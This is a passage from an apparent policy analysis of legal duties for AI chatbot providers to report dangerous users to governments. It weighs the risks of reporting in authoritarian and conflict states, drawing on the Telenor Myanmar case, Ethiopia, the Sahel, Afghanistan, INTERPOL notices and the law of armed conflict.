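The CLOUD Act lets the US government make agreements under which another country's authorities send orders directly to American companies. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must certify, with the secretary of state's agreement, that the country's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. The factors they consider include fair trials, free expression and bans on torture and arbitrary detention. Congress then has 180 days to object. Each order must concern a serious crime, be based on credible facts and be open to review by a court or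 other independent authority, and it may not target Americans.

Britain and Australia were the first countries to conclude agreements. Britain sent about 20,000 orders in the first two years, nearly all of them to intercept communications, while the United States sent 63 in the other direction, according to a Justice Department report to Congress. These figures suggest that removing the delay greatly increases demand. The agreements would not have helped the Brazilian police, because Brazil had no agreement and, more importantly, the police had no suspect before OpenAI's report. But the certification could be used to decide which foreign police forces may receive unrequested reports.

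The EU's e-evidence regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor in Spain, for example, order a provider's representative in Ireland to hand over data, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. For the contents of messages, the authorities in the provider's member state usually receive a copy of the order and can refuse it on limited grounds, including a manifest breach of fundamental rights. A chatbot falls under the regulation only if it lets users communicate with one another or if storing data is "a defining component" of the service. This raises a question similar to whether ChatGPT is a hosting service.

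The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 countries, not including the United States, signed it in Hanoi the following October. The treaty takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. It lets governments volunteer information to one another and requires them to help collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one that carries at least four years in prison. A government may refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe the other side wants to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Human rights groups object that the definition of a serious crime depends on each country's own penalties, and that some countries impose long sentences for criticising the government. The right to refuse partly answers this objection, but it protects people only if an official recognises the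 political motive and is willing to offend the other government.

### If many states copy the duty

Governments often copy one another's rules for online companies. By 2020, the Danish think tank Justitia had counted 25 countries that had adopted or proposed laws resembling Germany's Network Enforcement Act, including Russia, Venezuela and Turkey. Some of them cited the German law as a model. They copied the requirement that platforms remove illegal content, but many lacked Germany's independent courts or defined illegal content far more broadly. The American lawyer's 2015 warning that authoritarian governments would copy a reporting duty was reasonable, although such governments can also write one without a Western example, as China did.

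If 50 countries each required providers to report, a large provider would face 50 sets of triggers, deadlines and banned groups. It could try to apply each law to the right users, but it would need better information about their location and perhaps their nationality. Or it could use one low threshold for everyone, and a user in Denmark might then come under police suspicion because of another country's law. Smaller providers would probably block countries where fines were high and they had few users.

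A duty based on the company's nationality would cause a different problem. If American law made OpenAI report dangerous users anywhere in the world to the FBI, China could make the same demand of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot has users in many countries. DeepSeek might then have to report a Canadian to Beijing for discussing Tibetan independence with it. Canadian officials would find it hard to object to the principle if they had welcomed the FBI's help with Canadian users.

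Legislators can't stop other governments from copying a reporting duty, but they can write one that does less harm if copied. A duty limited to people inside the country and to threats of killing or serious injury is hard to turn against exiles, because nearly every state treats planning a murder as a crime. A duty to report supporters of listed groups is easier to misuse, because each government writes its own list. If Turkey copied the narrower law word for word, its authorities would receive no report about the teacher in Germany.

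## Reports to governments that are parties to an armed conflict

The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a yearly count by the Institute for Economics & Peace, an Australian think tank, puts deaths from terrorism in 2025 at 5,582, with 99 percent of them in countries affected by conflict. A duty to report planned attacks could therefore save the most lives where the authority receiving the reports belongs to a government that is a party to the conflict. Some of these governments also kill or torture people they suspect of terrorism, so a mistaken report could lead to a death there too.

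### What silence could cost

Deaths fell by 28 percent in 2025, and five countries accounted for about 70 percent of them.

| Country | Deaths in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Main armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1,139 | +6% | Pakistani Taliban |
| Burkina Faso | 846 | −45% | JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate |
| Nigeria | 750 | +46% | Islamic State's West African branch, Boko Haram |
| Niger | 703 | −26% | Islamic State, JNIM |
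| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 467 | +28% | Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate |

The institute places more than half of all terrorism deaths in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, while Africanews' *Sahel accounts for nearly half of all terror related deaths* (2026) gives a slightly lower share. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Nigeria together had about 47 percent, so the Sahel's share depends on which neighbouring countries are included.

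On 21 March 2025, gunmen opened fire on worshippers in a mosque in Fambita, a village in Niger, and killed at least 44 people. The authorities blamed Islamic State's Sahel branch. If one of the gunmen had planned the attack with a commercial chatbot and the provider had noticed, its silence would be hard to defend. A provider that reports users to the authorities in Canada but never in Niger would give the villagers of Fambita less protection than the pupils of Tumbler Ridge because Niger has a worse government.

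Nobody knows how many such attacks reports could stop, and many people in the rural Sahel have no internet connection. JNIM controls large rural areas of Burkina Faso and central Mali, so the army might not reach a village in time even with a good warning.

In Burkina Faso, most of the people a warning could have saved were fighting in the war. Of the 846 people killed in 2025, 643 were police or soldiers and 157 were civilians, down from 996 civilians the year before. JNIM now attacks army bases more often and villages less often, partly to win over people in the territory it has taken. A report about its plans would therefore usually have helped one armed force against another.

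### How a report can harm the person it names

Suppose a schoolteacher in a country at war asks a chatbot to polish a leaflet for a strike that the government's opponents have called. The law there requires providers to report supporters of terrorist groups, and the government has put its opponents on the terrorist list, which may take no more than a minister's signature. The provider therefore has to report her. Her account details and IP address give the authorities a name and a rough location. The report goes to military intelligence, which sends soldiers to her home that night without asking a judge.

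A Canadian government could also list a group unfairly, but the police would normally need a judge's permission to search the teacher's home, and prosecutors would have to prove their case in open court. In the armed conflict, she is in danger because no independent person checks the government's judgement before soldiers act on it.

A duty to report only threats to life would protect the teacher, but it would still cover a rebel who describes an ambush he is planning, and the report would go to the army he is fighting. Whether that is good depends partly on how the army treats prisoners.

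### Myanmar and Telenor

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. On 21 March the junta outlawed a committee representing the elected lawmakers. Human Rights Watch warned in *Myanmar elected lawmaker group declared illegal* (2021) that this increased the risk of arrest for activists and for journalists who reported on the committee. In May the junta declared the committee, the rival National Unity Government and that government's new armed wing terrorist groups. The anti-terrorism law bans membership of these groups and any contact with them, according to the German broadcaster DW. A conviction for affiliation carries ten years to life, according to The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Junta Declares National Unity Government, CRPH, Defense Forces as ‘Terrorist’ Groups* (2021).

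Telenor, a telecom company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had more than 18 million customers in Myanmar. After the coup, the military regularly demanded data on suspected opponents. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) report in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, an article for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, that the company handed over names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and last known locations. Telenor has admitted that it never refused a demand.

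One of these customers was Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper who had become a member of parliament. The military asked for his call logs on 31 October 2021, according to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*. (SOMO is a Dutch research group that supports the customers' lawsuit.) Telenor's local subsidiary handed over the logs even though it judged that doing so would probably lead to his arrest. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November. A closed court sentenced him to death in January 2022. In July, his widow learned from a newspaper that the junta had hanged him.

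In September 2021, the military asked Telenor's subsidiary for the data of Aung Thu, an activist who was in custody even though the authorities had withdrawn the sedition charge against him. The subsidiary consulted head office and complied. Police arrested him again at the prison gate on the day of his release, this time under terrorism laws, and he served more than three years.

Neither case proves that the data led to the arrest. The military already suspected both men, and Aung Thu says he saw no evidence at his trial. The Norwegian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies did not investigate individual cases. But it thought it "probable" that Telenor's data could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the military find its opponents, as quoted in Sharing4Good's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*.

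The junta accused Zeya Thaw of directing attacks, including a shooting on a Yangon commuter train that killed five police officers. If the accusation was true, a narrow duty to report threats to life would have covered him. The junta hanged him after a secret trial, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had organised killings or only opposed the junta. A foreign AI provider would have been no better placed to judge.

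Telenor answered demands about phone numbers that the military already had. A reporting duty would be worse for a dissident whom the military had not yet noticed, and the report could also include what the dissident had written.

In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit sued Telenor in Norway over at least 1,253 phone numbers, claiming about €9,000 for each customer. On 15 September police searched the company's headquarters on suspicion that it had aided crimes against humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor is now a formal suspect, which in Norwegian procedure comes before any indictment, and police are not investigating any individuals. The suspicion covers the period from the coup until Telenor sold the subsidiary on 25 March 2022, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken*. Police also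 suspect that Telenor broke sanctions law, because the sale included surveillance equipment and the foreign ministry had not approved it.

Two days after the search, a district court allowed the class action to proceed, as Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reported. Telenor appealed in October, arguing that the case does not meet the conditions for a class action. One customer has also complained about Norway to the body that enforces European market rules there, saying the authorities failed to protect his data when Telenor left (Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether Telenor broke the law by handing over the data.

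Myanmar's elected government had also used the terrorist label, applying it in August 2017 to a Rohingya armed group that had attacked police posts. The army described the campaign that followed as an operation against terrorists. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in that campaign, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). Any company that reported suspected supporters of the group during the campaign would have helped the army find Rohingya.

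### Ethiopia's change of list

The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) dominated Ethiopia's government from 1991 to 2018. War broke out between the TPLF and the federal government in November 2020, and in May 2021 the federal parliament declared the TPLF a terrorist organisation. The party had also run the Tigray region for three decades, so a great many Tigrayans had belonged to it or worked for it.

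In November 2021, as Tigrayan forces advanced towards the capital, Ethiopia's government declared a state of emergency that let the security forces detain suspected supporters of terrorist groups without a warrant. About two weeks later, the UN human rights office said that at least 1,000 people had probably been detained, most of them reportedly Tigrayans. A reporting duty based on the government's list of terrorist groups, which included the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), would have covered anyone who asked a chatbot to translate a TPLF statement. The police would have received these reports while they were arresting people largely because of their ethnicity.

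The two sides made peace in November 2022, and parliament took the TPLF off its terrorist list in March 2023. A day later the prime minister appointed Getachew Reda, who had been the party's spokesman during the war, to lead Tigray's interim administration. Peace does not erase reports made during a war, so the police could still act against the people named in them.

A joint investigation by the UN human rights office and Ethiopia's human rights commission found reasonable grounds to believe that all sides, including the TPLF, had committed abuses, some of which may amount to war crimes. A report that Tigrayan fighters were planning to massacre villagers would have been worth making. But a provider could not have used the terrorist list to identify such cases, because the list covered translators as well as killers.

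### Armies in the Sahel

A Human Rights Watch investigation found that soldiers in Burkina Faso killed at least 223 civilians, including at least 56 children, in the villages of Nondin and Soro on a single day in February 2024. A survivor recalled the soldiers accusing the villagers of not telling the army about the jihadists' movements. The government rejected the findings and suspended the BBC and Voice of America from the radio for reporting them.

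The Global Terrorism Index leaves out these deaths because it counts only violence by non-state groups. The soldiers killed more civilians that day than the index recorded terrorists killing in Burkina Faso in all of 2025. The index is a fair measure of what armed groups do, but it can't be used to judge whether people in the country have more to fear from those groups or from the authorities that would receive a report.

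The UN human rights office concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people over five days in March 2022 in Moura, a town in central Mali, and that most of the dead had been executed. Mali's government said that the dead were terrorists. Soldiers picked out some suspects by their long beards or short trousers. A provider's report that a man had asked for a translation of a jihadist sermon would be better evidence than a beard, but it would go to the same soldiers.

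Abuse by the army also helps the armed groups recruit. The institute reports that 71 percent of recruits in sub-Saharan Africa gave human rights abuse by state security forces as the tipping point. The figure seems to come from a 2023 study by the UN Development Programme, where it covered only recruits who described a specific triggering event, roughly half of those who joined voluntarily. Even so, it suggests that if a report leads soldiers to kill an innocent man, some of his relatives may join the insurgents.

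### Afghanistan, where the listed movement governs

The United States has treated the Taliban as a terrorist organisation for sanctions purposes since 2002. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, Sirajuddin Haqqani became interior minister, in charge of the police. He leads the Haqqani network, which the United States lists separately as a foreign terrorist organisation. Until 2025 the United States also offered $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

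Islamic State's Afghan branch, an enemy of the Taliban, has bombed Shia mosques and schools in Kabul. If a provider learned of a similar plot, the police best placed to stop it would answer to Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban's interior minister. American sanctions complicate contact with him, although the US Treasury has licensed most ordinary dealings with Afghan ministries. A warning that named only the target would be easier to justify than one that also named a suspect, whom the Taliban might torture.

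The Taliban also use their police against former enemies. They announced a general amnesty in 2021, but the UN mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces between then and June 2023. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban controlled databases of fingerprints, faces and eye scans that foreign governments had helped to build for the previous government. Police reports can pass to a new government in the same way. If a provider had told the Afghan police in 2020 about a Taliban supporter's threats against an army interpreter, its report would have named both men, and the Taliban might have obtained it a year later.

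Afghanistan ranked outside the index's ten worst-affected countries this year, for the first time since the index began. Terrorist attacks there have declined, but the count also now excludes the Taliban's violence because they are now the state.

A report about the Pakistani Taliban would be dangerous for another reason. Pakistan accuses the Afghan Taliban of supporting the group, which killed 637 people in Pakistan in 2025. In February 2026 the dispute became open war, and Pakistan launched airstrikes on Kabul and Kandahar. If a provider found one of the group's planners using a chatbot in eastern Afghanistan and told Pakistan, Pakistan might bomb the house where he was staying. If the provider told the Afghan police instead, and Pakistan's accusation is right, someone might warn him.

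### INTERPOL notices and the accounts of charities

States have also misused systems they built to cooperate against ordinary crime, such as the red notices that INTERPOL, the international police organisation, circulates. In a red notice, one country asks police elsewhere to find someone and hold them for extradition. INTERPOL's constitution bars it from political, military, religious or racial matters. Since 2016 a dedicated team has reviewed notices, and people can appeal to an independent commission.

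Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, flew to Thailand for his honeymoon in November 2018. Bahrain had obtained an INTERPOL red notice against him, and Australian police told Thailand that he was coming. INTERPOL cancelled the notice within days, because its rules bar notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, but Thailand held him until February. The Australian police had passed on accurate information but apparently did not know that he was a refugee. A provider reporting by nationality and location could easily make the same mistake.

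China accused Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had worked with activists in Turkey, of terrorism. Moroccan police detained him on a red notice when he landed in Casablanca in July 2021. INTERPOL cancelled the notice in August after a review, but Morocco kept him in prison until February 2025. A country that has acted on a report may therefore keep holding the person after the report is withdrawn.

Governments have misused rules against terrorist financing in similar ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, asked countries to stop terrorists from abusing charities. In December 2020, weeks before a presidential election, Uganda's financial intelligence unit had banks freeze the accounts of two prominent civil society groups on suspicion of terrorist financing. The unit is Uganda's equivalent of Canada's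 FINTRAC, so sending reports to such an office rather than directly to the police does not help much if the government controls the office.

Court review may not do much to protect people whom a government accuses of supporting terrorism. In 2020, Nigeria's central bank froze the accounts of 20 people and organisations linked to protests against police brutality. A judge approved a 90-day freeze after the bank alleged possible terrorist financing, without the account holders having a chance to respond. The bank lifted the restrictions in February 2021.

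In October 2021, Israel designated six Palestinian civil society groups as terrorist organisations, calling them a front for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, an armed group. In July 2022, nine European governments said Israel had given them no substantial information that would justify changing their policy towards the groups. Israel may hold intelligence it did not share. But a provider that had to follow Israel's list would have been reporting people European governments were openly working with.

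FATF has acknowledged the problem. In 2023, after the rules had been in place for two decades, it revised its standard to require that measures be focused and proportionate and not unduly disrupt legitimate charities. These cases show that a political exception in the rules has not been enough to prevent misuse. They don't show that the systems do more harm than good, since INTERPOL notices have also led to the arrest of many real murderers.

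### What the law of armed conflict says

The law of armed conflict applies to every side in a war, whoever started it. It lets fighters attack enemy soldiers but forbids them to attack civilians, kill prisoners or try to terrorise the population. A rebel who ambushes an army patrol therefore commits no war crime if he spares civilians and anyone who surrenders. His own government can still prosecute him for murder or terrorism, because rebels in a civil war do not have the immunity that a foreign state's soldiers have for ordinary acts of war.

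An ambush on a patrol and the bombing of a market can therefore be the same offence under a country's terrorism law, though only the bombing is a war crime. A reporting duty based on that law would treat them alike. It would also usually miss soldiers who plan a massacre, since most people would not call a state's army a terrorist group. Even if a provider did report the soldiers, the report might go to their own commanders. A duty to report anyone planning to kill would cover the soldiers, but it would also cover an officer using a chatbot to plan a lawful raid.

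Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued guidance with three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause the harm directly. And the person must intend it to support one side against another. The guidance is not binding, and some governments, including the United States, take a broader view of who counts as taking a direct part.

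Under the ICRC's tests, people who write propaganda, recruit or raise money for an armed group are generally still civilians, and it is unlawful to attack them for it. A duty to report support for terrorism would mostly identify users like these. If a provider sends their names and locations to an army in a terrorism report, soldiers may treat them as targets even though the law protects them.

The tests also apply to the person who makes the report. The ICRC counts passing on tactical information for a specific attack as direct participation. An employee who gave an army a fighter's current location so that it could bomb him would probably meet all three tests. An employee who told the police about a planned bombing of a market probably would not meet them all, because the purpose is to save civilians, not to help one side win. Lawyers could disagree about a warning of an ambush, which falls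 between these two cases.

This question has arisen in Ukraine, which in 2022 launched a chatbot called eVorog ("e-enemy") through which civilians report the positions of Russian troops. Lawyers have debated whether civilians who send such reports become lawful targets while doing so. According to UN investigators, Russian soldiers in occupied towns near Kyiv searched residents' phones and killed people they suspected of passing on Russian positions. Soldiers may not execute a civilian they have captured, even if he was taking a direct part in hostilities.

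### Companies and their local staff

Armed groups have punished companies they believed were informing on them. In 2008 the Taliban said that foreign forces were using mobile phone signals to track fighters. They demanded that Afghan operators switch off their networks at night, and attacked the masts of companies that did not comply. Boko Haram destroyed phone masts across northern Nigeria in September 2012 and accused the operators of helping the security forces. A phone mast is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. A reporting duty would give armed groups a reason to believe that every AI provider was working for the government.

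The government can threaten staff too. Telenor told Reuters that its employees in Myanmar risked prison, torture or the death penalty if they disobeyed, and that it had "no real choice". Telenor (2025) replied to the OECD complaint that an employer cannot give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk. The Norwegian office had criticised the company for considering its employees' safety but not doing enough for other people at risk, including its customers.

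Telenor is right that it could not ask a clerk in Yangon to risk death for a customer, but staff in Norway also took part in the decisions. Under the company's procedure, a local team assessed each demand and sent those that violated human rights or lacked a legal basis to the Norwegian team. According to SOMO, that team recommended compliance in several cases. Moving the decision abroad did not solve the problem, because a refusal from Oslo might still have led to reprisals in Yangon. The assessments mainly produced a written record that Telenor had understood the danger, and its customers' lawyers are now using that record against the company.

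Telenor had also published information about official demands for customer data until the authorities forced it to stop after the coup. A law like Canada's Bill C-34, which relies on providers to disclose their referrals, would fail in a country whose government can force them to stop publishing.

An AI provider can refuse a government's order more easily than a phone company can, because it needs no masts, shops or engineers in a country to serve people there. If it has no local staff or assets, it risks little more than being blocked. Some governments therefore require foreign internet companies to have staff in the country. India's 2021 rules make large social media platforms employ a compliance officer who lives there and can face prosecution. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russia threatened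 to prosecute their local employees.

Reviewers can be at risk even when they work abroad, because people who read Burmese, Tigrinya or Fulfulde well often have relatives where those languages are spoken. Ethiopian moderators who checked Facebook posts for a contractor in Kenya said that the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group, had threatened them for removing its videos, according to court papers that Reuters described in December 2024. A reviewer who sent a fighter's name to the Ethiopian government would have given the group a stronger motive for threats than these moderators did by deleting posts. Reviewers who refused to report might worry about what the government would do to their relatives in Ethiopia.

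## Rules for reporting in conflict states

Lawmakers could choose among at least seven rules for reporting in countries at war. Applying them to the same two users is the easiest way to see how they differ.

Suppose a country's army is fighting a rebel movement. The government lists the rebels as terrorists, most other states do not, and both sides have killed prisoners. In one week, reviewers at an American AI provider read two conversations from the same town. One user is working out how to hide a bomb under a market stall on Saturday, when the market will be full, and the other is working out where to bury explosives on a road that an army convoy will use on Monday. The reviewers believe both users are serious.

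OpenAI would treat a planned market bombing and a planned attack on soldiers alike under its present standard, since each poses an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Under the law of armed conflict, only the market bombing would normally be a war crime. According to the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, treaties against terrorism should never cover attacks on soldiers that the law of war does not prohibit. The ICRC also warns that fighters have less reason to spare civilians when governments call every rebel attack terrorism.

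It is still unclear what a provider should do about the convoy. The soldiers may be conscripts, and their government may prosecute anyone who tries to kill them. Even so, in *R v Gul* (2013) the UK Supreme Court upheld Britain's broad definition of terrorism but called it "concerningly wide", and noted that South Africa, like Canada, leaves out acts that the law of armed conflict regulates.

| Rule | Market bomb | Convoy attack | What can go wrong |
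|---|---|---|---|
| Report to every government | Government gets the name | Government gets the name | Soldiers kill or torture the wrong person |
| Exclude listed states | Nobody learns of it | Nobody learns of it | The bomb goes off |
| Human-rights test for each case | Probably a report | Probably no report | Slow or inconsistent decisions |
| Threats to civilians only, normally without a name | Police get the place and time | Nobody learns of it | The bomber tries again elsewhere |
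| Home state decides | Home state gets the name and may warn | Home state gets the name and may tell an ally | Foreign policy decides who lives |
| Warn people on the ground | Traders or an aid organisation hear of it | Perhaps people living by the road | Soldiers suspect the messenger |
| Preserve the data | An investigator may see it later | Probably nobody sees it | It comes too late to save anyone |

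### Reporting to every government

The simplest rule would have the provider give both names to the government, as it would in Canada. This would make both shoppers and soldiers safer, and the provider would not have to judge governments, which a company has little standing to do. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* describes the company as "not elected" and not an oversight body.

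Reporting would endanger the two users, anyone whom soldiers found with them, and anyone the reviewers had misjudged. The convoy report would also help one army against its enemy, and the rebels might take revenge on the provider's staff.

Facebook's record in Myanmar shows the risk of trusting a government's view of who is dangerous. Some activists criticised the company for banning a Rohingya armed group while the army could still use the platform, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020). Facebook later removed a page called "Anti Terrorist News" that it attributed to members of the police. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that UN investigators found the army had secretly run pages portraying the Rohingya as a violent, terrorist threat to the country. If Facebook had reported suspected Rohingya militants to Myanmar in 2017, the reports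 would have gone to the government whose army ran these pages.

### Excluding some states

If the country were on an exclusion list, the provider would tell nobody about either user. That would protect both of them, and anyone the reviewers had wrongly suspected, but it would leave the shoppers in danger.

A provider could quickly write a list of excluded countries, but the easiest ones for it to exclude would be those where it earns little. A government has more authority to write one. The United States already judges other states' human rights records when it makes agreements under the CLOUD Act, though it approves states one at a time instead of excluding them. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the attorney general must explain to Congress how a state meets each condition for an agreement, publish the decision and review it every five years. Nobody can challenge the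 decision in court.

A list of approved states causes less offence than a list of excluded ones, because a government missing from the approved list may not have applied. But few governments at war would qualify, so the list would leave out most of the places where terrorism kills the most people. Five years is also too long between reviews, since Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022 and other governments could change just as quickly.

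Diplomatic pressure would affect either kind of list. In 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, took the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen off a UN list of forces that kill and maim children. He said publicly that he had considered the risk that countries would stop funding UN programmes. In June 2017 Rex Tillerson, the US secretary of state, overruled his department's experts and left Myanmar off a list of governments that use child soldiers. The army began its campaign against the Rohingya two months later. An independent panel that published its reasons would probably resist pressure better than a minister, although governments would still choose its members.

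A government excluded from receiving reports could punish the provider. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021 after the company deleted a post by the president. When it lifted the block, it announced that Twitter had agreed to set up a local legal entity and appoint a representative. Governments can arrest local staff, as Telenor feared would happen in Myanmar. A law in the provider's home country that forbade reports to excluded states would help it explain a refusal, but Brazil charged a Microsoft employee even though American law prohibited the company from complying. A provider without local staff could accept a block, but residents would then lose the service.

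If a company knew about a planned market bombing but kept quiet because of the government's crimes, and the bomb went off, the victims' families could fairly ask why. Some of those crimes may have been committed against them. Supporters of excluding such governments from reporting can answer that reports also get people killed, and that those deaths are harder to see. This is a good answer when the report contains a name, but a poor one when it would only tell the police to close the market, which puts few people at risk. An exclusion list is therefore easier to defend if it controls who receives names but still allows warnings.

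The UN Security Council has made a similar distinction in its sanctions, so that states can freeze an armed group's money and still let food reach the people living under it. In December 2022 it exempted humanitarian aid from UN asset freezes, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022). Two years later it extended the exemption indefinitely for its sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, as IPI Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) describes.

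### A human-rights test for each case

Reviewers could consider the likely effects of each report instead of relying on a list. OpenAI already applies a similar test to government data requests. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025), it complies with legal process only if that process is consistent with international human rights norms. Emergencies that threaten death or serious injury are a separate ground for disclosure. OpenAI could apply the same human-rights condition to its own referrals, since a government's methods matter just as much when the provider makes the first contact.

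The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and a UN working group on business and human rights have a fuller method, called heightened due diligence. Companies normally look for harm their business may do to people, but in a conflict area they should also examine their effect on the conflict itself, according to UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022). Giving the police the market bomber's name might lead to his torture, but it could save dozens of people and would hardly change the course of the war. Naming the convoy attacker would directly help one army. A reviewer who followed the guidance would probably report the market bomber but not the convoy attacker.

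UNDP wrote its guidance for businesses that can take months over a decision, but the reviewer has until Saturday. The provider would have to do most of the work in advance, by recording which police force it could contact in each country at war and how that force treats prisoners. The reviewer would then mainly have to judge the conversation when an alert came in. UNDP's training guide *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2025) breaks due diligence into steps that would suit this preparation.

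INTERPOL has more experience of judging individual cases. According to its *Repository of Practice* (2024), staff applying the ban on political and military matters generally refuse to handle data about acts in an armed conflict unless the acts amount to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. INTERPOL could therefore accept a request about the market bomber, but probably not one about the convoy attacker.

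INTERPOL's approach to terrorism could lead to a different answer about the convoy. Staff consider how many states regard the suspect's group as terrorist. For Islamic State, travelling to join may be enough for a notice. If only the requesting country and a few like-minded states use the label, the suspect must have committed an act that is a crime in itself, such as indiscriminate mass killing. In an intermediate case, INTERPOL accepted a notice for a senior member of a group that several countries had listed and that had bombed police and soldiers and taken hostages. A provider that copied this scale might report a convoy attacker from a widely condemned group but not one from a group that few states regard as terrorist.

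One part of INTERPOL's practice would work well for AI providers. INTERPOL refused to issue a notice for an alleged member of Islamic State because the requesting country did not describe anything he had done. A provider could likewise refuse to report anyone merely for belonging to a listed group.

Unlike INTERPOL, which does not weigh evidence, a provider has the conversation itself and can assess it. But it would also need a way to correct mistakes quickly, because an army could kill someone the provider had wrongly named. INTERPOL has no quick way to do this. ECBA (2026), an association of European criminal lawyers, complained that requests to delete data commonly take longer than the nine-month limit, and that without clear deadlines for replying, a government can keep a red notice in force by stalling.

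### Warning of threats to civilians without giving a name

A narrower rule would cover only threats to civilians' lives and would withhold the user's identity unless the police needed it to stop the attack. For example, the provider would tell the police that someone planned to bomb a market on Saturday, but it would not report a planned attack on a military convoy.

This rule does the least damage when the reviewers are wrong. If the suspected bomber turns out to be a novelist, the traders lose a day's income, but soldiers don't learn his name. The loss would still hurt people who live on each day's sales, and rebels could cause it deliberately by typing false threats, so reviewers would need good grounds for a warning.

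If a provider warns the police of a real threat but withholds the suspect's name, the attack may still happen. When the target is a market, the police can search the stalls and close it, but the bomber can wait a week or choose a bus station. In a small town, the police may guess who he is or arrest every young man they associate with the rebels. If he tries again, the provider must either give his name to people who may torture him or leave others exposed to his bomb. The rule could allow disclosure at that point if two senior reviewers agreed that a warning alone would fail, and if the name went to the police and not to the army.

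Real cases would also mix civilians and soldiers more than these two do. The convoy might pass the market or carry soldiers' families. Police officers normally count as civilians under the law of war, but in some countries they fight alongside the army. Reviewers could treat any plan that would foreseeably kill civilians as a threat to civilians, whatever its target. They would then sometimes warn of a lawful attack, because the law of war allows civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

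The government would object that its soldiers are citizens too. A foreign company would struggle to answer this objection because it cannot know whose cause is just. But an army has scouts and intelligence officers to protect its convoys, while shoppers have no comparable protection.

If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a provider could give a foreign police force the user's name but could not describe the plot, because the Act's ban on disclosing contents extends to information about what a message means. Congress would then have to amend the Act to let providers warn of a plot without naming the user.

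### Letting the company's home state decide

The provider could instead report both users to its own government and leave the rest to officials, who have embassies and often have intelligence that the provider lacks. The Act's emergency exception would let an American provider give the FBI the conversations about both plots.

Under a 2015 US directive, an intelligence agency that learns of a specific threat to kill someone, including a foreigner, must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The agency need not warn a victim who is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. The directive would therefore require a warning about the market plot but not about the convoy plot.

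Governments can warn even hostile states about terrorist attacks. American officials said they had warned Iran before Islamic State bombers killed about 90 people in Kerman in January 2024, and Russia before gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall that March. Neither country prevented the attack, so even a good warning may achieve little if the recipient distrusts the sender or cannot find the attackers.

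What happened to the convoy attacker would probably depend on the foreign policy of the provider's home state. A home state that arms the government could pass on his name and location, and the army could bomb his house, while one that sympathises with the rebels could keep the report to itself. Either way, the provider would be supplying its own government with intelligence about people in other countries' wars.

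The provider also can't control who receives a name after reporting it. The RCMP gave American officials inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria. In 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry later cleared him and concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on the RCMP's information when they decided to send him there.

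Under a 2019 Canadian law, government directions bar agencies from giving information to a foreign body if doing so would create a substantial risk of mistreatment that the agencies cannot reduce. But the law defines mistreatment as torture or other cruel treatment, so it may not cover an official who enables an airstrike by telling an ally where a rebel is sleeping.

The CLOUD Act also has a gap. Under the U.S. Code, a partner state may not order data from a company on behalf of a third government. The ban concerns the purpose of the order, so a partner that obtained data for its own investigation could apparently share it with a third government afterwards.

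A reporting law could limit the use of each report to preventing the attack it describes, forbid its use in choosing military targets, and require a judge's consent before the home state passed on a name. But intelligence agencies work in secret, so outsiders would seldom discover a breach. A safer rule would have the provider send the home state only the warning at first and withhold the name until officials showed why they needed it.

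### Warning people directly

If the provider distrusts the police, it could warn the traders, the mayor or an aid organisation. Direct warnings have worked in Syria's war, where a company called Hala Systems used plane-spotters and sensors to predict air raids and alerted people in the likely target areas without the government's help. The only civilians to warn about the convoy attack would be those living by the road, and a message to them might soon reach the army.

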